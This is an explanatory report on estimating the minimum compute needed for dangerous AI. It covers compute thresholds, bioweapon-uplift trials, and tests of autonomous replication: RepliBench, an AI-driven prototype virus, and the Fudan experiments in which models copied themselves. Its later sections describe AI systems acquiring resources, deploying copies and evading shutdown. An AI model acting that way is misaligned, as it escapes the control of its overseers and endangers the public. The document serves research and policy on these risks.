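# The minimum cost of dangerous AI and the capability threshold it depends on

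## What a minimum cost for dangerous AI measures

The minimum cost of dangerous AI is the least computing power, or the least money, needed to obtain an AI system capable of serious harm. The idea comes from regulation and arms control. Developers make modern AI systems by running very large computations on specialised chips, which are expensive, countable and, in large numbers, hard to hide. A government could therefore limit the chips, or the size of the computations, to keep dangerous systems out of reach. Such a limit works only if it is below what a dangerous system needs, so setting one requires an estimate of that amount. Existing estimates range from 10^23 to 10^35 arithmetic operations, a factor of a trillion, and much of that gap exists because people are estimating different things.

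### Compute, and why governments count it

The minimum cost is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A FLOP count is a total amount of computation, while FLOPS is a rate, operations per second, that describes a chip or cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute limits, explains the distinction.

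Developers use FLOP for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model. Training takes far more FLOP than generating a single token (a word or piece of a word). For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter in use, so generating a token takes about 10^10 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's training at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough compute to generate some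 500 trillion tokens. A company with hundreds of millions of users can generate more than that, but a small group with one harmful purpose would not need that many.

Sources count training compute differently. By convention, the figure covers only the final pre-training run, the long first stage on general data, and excludes test runs and later refinements, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The difference used to be small because pre-training made up 90–99% of the total when legislators drafted the Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now put significant compute into the later stages, and official counts often miss it. In the full sense, training compute is all the FLOP used to produce a model, including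 post-training.

Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before a run begins and an inspector can check it afterwards. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they fall back on compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how the AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP and how the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of American export rules from early 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Crossing such a threshold brings requirements, so a regulator can tolerate some error in where it falls, but a ban leaves less room for error. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask what is the smallest amount of compute that governments would have to monitor to avoid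 the risks if they halted AI development. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for such a halt.) They say the answer depends on what scale of harm and which activities count, and they note that the threshold would have to be low if somebody could make an existing model dangerous by fine-tuning it.

### From chips to FLOP

One multiplication converts chips into FLOP: number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers; an "H100-equivalent" is any quantity of hardware with that speed. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real job achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored, a year at 50% utilisation gives

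16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

On the same assumptions:

| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 15 days | 3 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 5 months | 26 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 260 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 years | 2,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 400 years | 26,000 |

The assumed 50% utilisation is generous. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives 40% as typical for large mixture-of-experts models (models that use only a part of their parameters at a time) on H100s, which would reduce the year's total to 2.0 × 10^23. Using 8-bit arithmetic, however, doubles the speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8 bits, so in their estimate sixteen H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, compared with four years in the table. Both adjustments are small compared with the uncertainties that follow. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000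 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and the largest AI data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Four things that set the floor

The cost floor is the least compute or money with which a given actor, at a given date and from a given starting point, could obtain a system that meets a given threshold of danger. It is a function of four variables:

floor = F(threshold, date, actor, starting point)

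A number that leaves one of them open has no definite meaning.

Depending on which capabilities count as dangerous, the minimum compute for dangerous AI can be less than everyday work uses. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute behind several campaigns of societal harm, such as those using synthetic images and cloned voices, with the compute behind common business and academic jobs. Every one of the ordinary jobs needed more. The compute for a single biomedical experiment would produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A compute limit low enough to stop these campaigns would therefore also stop a great deal of legitimate research.

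Broad definitions have a similar effect, though it is less visible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to develop a system that does, or could be modified into either kind of system. There are good reasons for this definition when the aim is to keep the option of restraint open. But a system needs to meet only one of these conditions, so the minimum cost of "catastrophically dangerous AI" in this sense is the cost of meeting whichever condition is cheapest.

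The date attached to a minimum cost matters because training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years.

The cost also depends on the actor's training methods, not just its chips. Leading companies hold unpublished methods that let them train a given model with less compute, and Barnett and Scher count the theft of such secrets among the main ways dangerous AI could spread. Outsiders can only guess how much compute these methods save. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that the methods that became available to leading developers during 2026 reduce the compute needed about threefold. If he is right, an actor without them must spend about three times as much on compute to train the same model. A newcomer also pays for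 its own failed runs, which the usual count of training compute leaves out.

### What the starting point does to the price

gpt-oss-120b also shows how much the starting point alone can change the minimum cost. The example doesn't assume that the model is dangerous; it is useful because the compute used to train the model and the hardware needed to run it are both public. Training took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That is about 2,900 H100s for a month, or sixteen for fifteen years. Someone who downloads the finished model needs only one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100, to run it. The downloader gets the same capability without using any training FLOP, and is limited by memory instead.

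Imitation lies somewhere in between. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, can reach comparable abilities with substantially less compute. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. One per cent of gpt-oss-120b's training compute would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or ten weeks' work for sixteen H100s. *Learning to Reason* (2025) took a similar approach when it trained two 12-billion-parameter models on worked reasoning from gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and then tested them on mathematics. These compute figures don't show how much of the original model's ability passes to the new one, and good results in mathematics would be weak evidence that the new model could, say, troubleshoot laboratory work as well as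 the original.

One of the two models in that experiment came from Nvidia, which pre-trained it from scratch but included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the training data. The experimenters chose the other, from the French company Mistral, because it predates reasoning models and so could not have been trained on their output. A published figure for training a model "from nothing" may leave out the compute someone else used to train a teacher model.

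Running a bigger model takes more than one chip, but far fewer than training it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading open-weight model of late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a user would need about eighteen of them to store the parameters, plus more memory to run the model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run.

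Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the same access as downloading published weights, even if the owner never meant to release the model. Theft is also hard to undo, because weights can be copied as easily as any other file. Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Once a dangerous model has leaked, the minimum cost for anyone who can get a copy is the cost of running it, and there is no obvious way to raise that minimum again.

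### Demonstrations, forecasts and lower bounds

Even with all four variables settled, a figure for the minimum can be an upper bound, a forecast or a lower bound. If someone has built a system that meets the threshold with X FLOP, the minimum is at most X, which makes X an upper bound. A forecast is a best guess at the minimum and can be too high or too low. A lower bound is the claim that no method can meet the threshold with less than X FLOP.

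Demonstrations are the firmest of the published numbers, but people easily mistake them for minimums. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure is an upper bound on the compute Anthropic needed in 2026 to reach those models' capabilities. It is probably a loose bound, because a company trains the best model its budget allows and has no reason to look for the smallest model that would cross a danger threshold. The bound also holds at later dates and for actors with methods as good as Anthropic's, but a group working from published papers might need more.

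The disclosure also caught out some forecasters. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in their initial training; he now thinks they may have needed about half the chips he had assumed. Estimates like his work backwards from prices, profit margins and the hardware on the market, and an error of a few times over is unremarkable. (He also points out that "most" of the models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more than 10^26.)

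Forecasts for abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated extend much further. The figure of 10^35 FLOP comes from *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post that extrapolates from the length of the tasks that models can finish. The post defines a "weak" superintelligence as a system with a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human a hundred years, and uses the trend to estimate the compute required. The post describes this as speculation and notes that the data combine growth in compute with improvement in methods. If methods keep improving, the real requirement could be lower by many orders of magnitude.

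The low end of the trillionfold range, 10^23, comes from a treaty proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects several such proposals. One would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it altogether above 2.5 × 10^25, and another would set the threshold for an international consortium at 10^24. These figures are judgements about where a prudent government should stop, and they already include a safety margin. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they chose 10^24 because it is below the level at which they expect danger with the algorithms of 2025. The two ends of the range do not contradict each other, because the high end is a guess at what a hundred-year task would take on past trends, while the low end is a limit proposed as a precaution.

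The literature contains almost no real lower bounds because they are hard to prove, a common problem in computer science. One working example can show that X operations are enough, but showing that fewer would fail requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has invented. Engineers can calculate the least fuel a heat engine needs for a given job because thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any engine, whatever its design. No known law sets a minimum number of operations for a given level of competence.

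Scaling laws are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error on data it has not seen. For a fixed design and fixed data, they imply that a smaller run will fall short. That no longer follows if the design or data change, so scaling laws do not establish a minimum cost. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. This figure is not the minimum cost of arithmetic, since a pocket calculator can do the same operations with far less computation.

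A record of harmless small models also provides limited evidence. Scher and colleagues observe that models at the 10^22 scale have so far appeared harmless, but add that research could change this. Many attempts without a dangerous result show only that one is unlikely at that scale with the methods used.

An upper bound can show that a compute limit is too high. For example, if a dangerous system exists and took 10^24 FLOP to train, a limit of 10^25 will not prevent the next one. Showing that a limit is low enough would require a lower bound, and nobody has a useful one. Anyone setting a limit therefore has to rely on a forecast and a safety margin whose size is open to argument.

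### Four thresholds

Most of the debate about dangerous AI concerns four thresholds. A system gives meaningful help to weapons developers if a person or group can get substantially further towards a biological or other mass-casualty weapon with it than with the tools they already had. A system is capable of autonomous replication if it can obtain resources, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. AI research is automated when AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI systems. A system is broadly superhuman, or superintelligent, if it surpasses humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

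Abilities do not all rise together in existing models, so they do not fit neatly on one scale from weak to strong with a single rising cost. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, and that the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The choice of training data lowered one dangerous ability by itself, though only partly, since 81.0% is still a high score. The released model nearly equals Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of command-line work, with 65.7% against 66.4%, but is far behind on a set of very hard academic questions, at 39.4 against 65.8. Whether it counts as a near-peer of Opus 5.5 therefore depends on which ability is compared.

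AI systems can also be able to replicate without being highly capable in general. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. It uses open-weight models to break into computers, then runs those models on the computers' graphics chips to work out how to infect more. Barnett expects that some systems able to replicate would spread widely but still be far from capable of large-scale harm.

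For the same actor, date and starting point, superintelligence cannot cost less than weapons assistance, self-replication or automated AI research, because a system that outdid humans at nearly every cognitive task could presumably do all three. The definitions don't imply any ranking among those three. For example, a narrow biology model might help with a pathogen but be unable to rent a server to copy itself onto. Automated research can also lower the cost of the other capabilities, since whoever runs a system that improves AI methods can expect to pay less for the next system. An actor who could never afford to train a superintelligence directly might therefore reach it by first obtaining an automated researcher.

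## Meaningful help to weapons developers

An AI system gives a weapons developer uplift if it makes success more likely than it would be with the tools that person already had. For a single step of the work,

uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success with the baseline tools)

though researchers often report the ratio of the two probabilities instead. The difference and the ratio can leave quite different impressions. Suppose a weapon takes three steps, and someone has a 50% chance at the first, 50% at the second and 2% at the third. The chance of finishing is the product of the three, or 0.5%. An AI system that raises the first two chances to 90% raises the chance of finishing to about 1.6%. That is a threefold uplift as a ratio, but only about one percentage point as a difference, and the third step still stops almost everyone.

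Whether help is meaningful also depends on who receives it. A novice has the most to learn and therefore the most to gain, but starts with a very low chance of success. A trained scientist may lack expertise in only one speciality. A state programme can hire the specialists it needs, so AI might save it time without making success much more likely.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to judge an increase in risk against an appropriate base case. If the baseline includes every AI model already on the market, a new model that merely equals the best of them gives no uplift, however dangerous both are. For estimating a cost floor, a fixed baseline from before capable AI makes more sense, because the aim is to find out what someone could do with such a system,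 whether or not similar ones already exist.

### Where the companies draw the line

Three leading developers have set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons that settle some of these questions. The thresholds are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

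| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the system must do | Baseline | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not specified | Potentially catastrophic |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
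| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention | Not specified | Potentially millions of deaths |
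| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift in Google's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Severe |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift that creates a material risk of attacks | No generative AI | Significant but not severe |

Anthropic's first threshold, OpenAI's High and Google's critical level cover roughly the same risk, an amateur or small group with a known weapon. But Anthropic's threshold requires that a model help with deploying the weapon as well as making it, so a model useful only in the laboratory could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic and OpenAI each add a higher threshold for new weapons, whereas Google adds a lower one for smaller attacks. Google also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI is only researching the risk from those for now, and Anthropic's two weapons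 thresholds leave them out.

None of the three companies says how much uplift is enough. "Significantly" and "meaningful" have no number attached, so even a precise trial result cannot by itself settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. The wording also changes. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to better fit the threat it had in mind. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra*, placing a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

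### The companies' decisions since 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said that the company expected its coming models to reach the High level. OpenAI then treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as having reached that level. Its *ChatGPT agent* safety documentation says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and that it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

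Anthropic had made a similar move in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had run trials in which novices worked on acquiring a biological weapon with and without the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter designation. It also notes that such studies had been small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has since promised to keep at least these protections for models at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

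These decisions are good evidence that the developers took the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that their models would enable a novice to build a weapon. A company that applies safeguards because it cannot rule out uplift has in effect lowered its threshold from "gives meaningful help" to "might give meaningful help". A compute estimate based on such decisions therefore uses the lower threshold.

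### Two trials of novices

Two larger studies came out in February 2026, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Some participants could use several leading AI models, and others had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, the odds ratio in favour of AI was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The team describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, which slightly overstates the gain because odds are not the same as accuracy. In their adjusted figures, accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

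On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts without it. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison partly reflects time spent. Assignment was also not fully random. Ten participants, who took the short written tests, alternated between working with and without AI. This controls for differences in ability, but they may have carried lessons from one condition to the other.

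The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

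Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On individual tasks, the AI group usually did somewhat better. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could plausibly explain that gap. Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced success, so the data are compatible with a slight reduction, no effect or a substantial increase.

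This result does not rule out uplift from AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion, and 73% for a tripling. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. With more than eight weeks, people might turn that progress into completed work, or they might just get stuck later.

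### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

Both studies used much the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so stronger models can't explain the gap. The difference in tasks is a likelier explanation. A written test gives credit for each answer separately, while a laboratory workflow can fail because of one weak step, as in the three-step example above, even if the advice on the other steps was good.

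Hong and colleagues found that assembling DNA was such a step. The models gave participants usable instructions for routine procedures, but for DNA assembly they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than participants without it, and those requests were correct about as often. An expert might have noticed the models' errors, but a novice often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, or doesn't know what to ask next.

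Written instructions don't convey all of the skill required. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense because video can show what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample free of contamination. Benchmarks made up of expert-written questions don't test whether a beginner can physically carry out the answer.

The participants may also have used AI poorly. In the Zhang study, models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have closed the gap.

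However, the computer-based study found no AI advantage on a long virology design problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The results were 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. They suspect that providing the paper removed the hardest part of the task, which was finding it. The result is shaky because they also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift on written tasks comes from finding and understanding published knowledge, which is less useful to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

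Neither study sets an upper limit on present risk. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since models and users' skill with them are both improving. Their participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, but they could work no more than four hours a day and could not study at home. Several generations of models have been released since mid-2025.

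### What the threshold costs in compute

Very few models have both publicly known training compute and a tested ability to help with weapons, and estimating the minimum compute requires both. The developers of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 have not disclosed how much compute they used, so the two trials provide considerable evidence about uplift but almost none about how many FLOP it requires.

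The most useful case is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Before releasing it, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as an attacker could. According to the model card, the company trained a version to stop refusing harmful requests, to browse the web and to use expert material relevant to biological risk. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but it also had better training methods and more biological expertise than most attackers would.

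Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most Claude models of 2026 gives the upper end. Those models are presumably at least as capable in biology as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic judged to warrant ASL-3 protections. If so, 10^26 FLOP was enough in 2026, with Anthropic's methods, to build a model whose developer could not rule out that it would meaningfully help a novice.

That puts the minimum compute for this precautionary version of the threshold between 5 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, for a leading developer training from scratch in 2025 or 2026. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 90 days of training on 5,000 H100s. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would not be surprising. The lower end is especially uncertain because it rests on a single model that fell short of the threshold in August 2025. The upper end depends on an inference about models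 whose individual compute figures Anthropic has not published.

A stricter version of the threshold would require that novices with the model finish the laboratory work much more often than novices without it. No published trial has shown this for a model of any size, so the minimum cost of meeting this version has no known upper bound. The whole cost range is irrelevant to someone who can download a model that already meets the threshold, or that could meet it with fine-tuning.

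### Biology models that are not general

All of this assumes a general-purpose model, one that can read papers, answer questions and write code. Some biological models, trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences, do much less. They predict things like how a change to a protein would affect what it does. Such a model can't give a beginner basic lab advice, but it might help a specialist with a design problem that no chatbot could solve.

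Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, imposed reporting requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 1,000 times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Raman and colleagues note that the order has had no force since January 20, 2025.

The lower figure was a precaution, since nobody had shown that a biological model trained with 10^23 FLOP gives dangerous uplift. But a separate threshold for biological models makes sense. A narrow model doesn't need to use compute to learn history, law or French, so its total FLOP count is a weaker indicator of what it can do in its own field. The word "primarily" is a weakness, because a developer could add enough ordinary text to a biological model's training data to move it into the general category, where the threshold is a thousand times higher.

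Narrow models by themselves probably don't lower the minimum cost of meaningfully helping a novice. Participants in the laboratory trial struggled with cells and materials, and a sequence predictor would not have solved most of those problems. But for a trained scientist trying to make something new, a narrow model might supply the missing expertise at much lower cost than a general one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher thresholds are closer to this second case.

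The risk is harder to dismiss when a general model is combined with a specialised one, because the general model could operate the specialised tool for a user who doesn't understand it. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific systems, such as Biomni Lab, that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Sequence errors were among the main obstacles for the AI users in their trial. A developer could download the general model for free and pay only to train the specialised one. Raman and colleagues complain that safety frameworks focus on advanced frontier abilities and so overlook smaller, specialised tools. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on total training compute would rule out a general model that needs 10^25 FLOP but allow ten biological models at 10^23 FLOP each.

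### If less severe harm counts

The severity of the harm affects the estimate even more than the word "general" does. *Small models, big threats*, by Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND, considers harms much less severe than those of a mass-casualty weapon: disinformation, sexual extortion, voice-cloning fraud and targeted phishing. Puri took past campaigns, including the automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and a business scam that cost companies millions of dollars, and broke each down into the posts, images and recordings it would require. He then measured the computing power that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters needed to generate this material on a V100, a data-centre chip several years older than the H100.

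Ten V100s were enough to meet even the high estimates for every campaign. Ten second-hand V100s cost a few thousand dollars, and one high-end Apple desktop chip could handle many of the campaigns. These figures cover only running the models and don't show that the campaigns would work. Puri cites separate experiments on that point, including one in which open models as small as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

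A rough calculation turns this into training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a seven-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens would need

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP,

or around four months on sixteen H100s. If mass persuasion counts as dangerous, then, the floor is at most about 10^23 FLOP, some two hundred times lower than the central guess for weapons assistance. For image-based abuse it is lower still. The original "DeepNude" app, which produced fake nude pictures of real people, used a variant of a lightweight image model called pix2pix.

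People are already suffering these harms, but the weapons thresholds describe much more severe ones. Puri quotes an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of people dead or gravely injured. Anyone who quotes a floor of 10^23 FLOP for "AI misuse" should say which level of harm they mean.

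### Removing dangerous material from training

If a model can't help with weapons because it never learned about them, a developer could perhaps train a much larger one without crossing the threshold. The best-known recent attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, Moonshot's with Kimi K3.1 Pro, concerns hacking rather than biology. It lowered the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% that The Next Web reported in October 2026 for the model's predecessor.

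Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the tasks. The new model is still much better at hacking than the previous one, presumably because hacking mostly requires knowing how software works, and Moonshot could hardly remove that knowledge from a model it sells to programmers.

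Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training might work better in biology, because the most dangerous knowledge about pathogens is more specialised and a model could be useful to most customers without it. But the model can still get the missing material when it runs. The novices who received the key virology paper did as well without AI as others did with it, and a model that can read the same paper depends less on having memorised it. A user with the weights can also cheaply fine-tune the missing material back in.

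Removal therefore raises the cost for people who depend on someone else's model by the price of restoring what is missing, but not for a developer who wants the dangerous ability and trains a model from scratch. Such a developer chooses the training data.

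## Replication without human help

A model that helps with weapons does harm only through a person who wants a weapon, but an AI system capable of autonomous replication needs no such person once it is running. The compute needed to build one depends mostly on how much resistance a system must overcome to meet the definition. Fairly small models can already copy themselves when researchers set things up for them, but nobody has shown an AI system keeping itself running for long while people try to shut it down.

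### Copying and surviving

The usual definition comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
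- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve them;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. This omission also suits an estimate of the minimum cost, since a replicator built on an open-weight model does not need to escape from a developer.

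METR now uses the term "rogue replication", which it defines as requiring a system to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown attempts. Those it would have to evade include law enforcement and fraud prevention teams, according to METR.

Copying and surviving are easy to confuse because both involve a model making a copy of itself. Copying files on request and starting the copy is only installation. Surviving means that the copy still has a machine to run on a month later, after the bill has arrived and someone has tried to remove it. Computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine without human input, existed long before language models, so copying alone doesn't require AI. A model might add the ability to handle a machine or defence that nobody prepared it for, so a test is informative only if it leaves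 the model something to work out.

### Tests of the separate abilities

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, meaning models connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, from GPT-4 and an early Claude. They gave the agents 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a consenting student, with the emails intercepted. For most tasks, they supplied the accounts an agent would need. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Since the researchers had chosen tasks easier than real replication, they concluded that these agents were far from capable of it, but they did not think the tests could rule out replication by the next generation of models.

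In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a larger set of tests called *RepliBench*. It measures whether a model can obtain its own weights, obtain money or compute, deploy copies onto new machines, and persist there. Its 20 families of tasks include opening a cloud account, passing an identity check and creating a copy that can make a further copy. AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it could. The best of seven leading models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9.

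Those scores are more generous than they look. AISI counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance on each one reaches 50%:

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5

A replicator on the real internet might not get ten attempts, because a failed attempt can alert a bank or a system administrator. A system with hundreds of copies could tolerate many more failures. All the models failed the identity check, and they had trouble setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

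Scores have risen quickly since then. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 scored below 5% and two models of summer 2025 scored above 60%, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 2025 models were still better at obtaining money and compute than at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

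AISI says that a model that fails the individual tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all may still fail when it has to combine them. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four successive stages has a 13% chance of completing all four. Persistence is harder still, because a copy has to survive indefinitely. A copy with a 95% chance of surviving any given week has only a 7% chance of lasting a year.

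### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence at once by telling two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the local device. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. The researchers had put the model's weights and code in a folder on the machine, and the copy ran on that same machine. Some failures were basic. Llama sometimes failed to account for a working copy needing a running language model, and one system shut down its own model while trying to fix an error.

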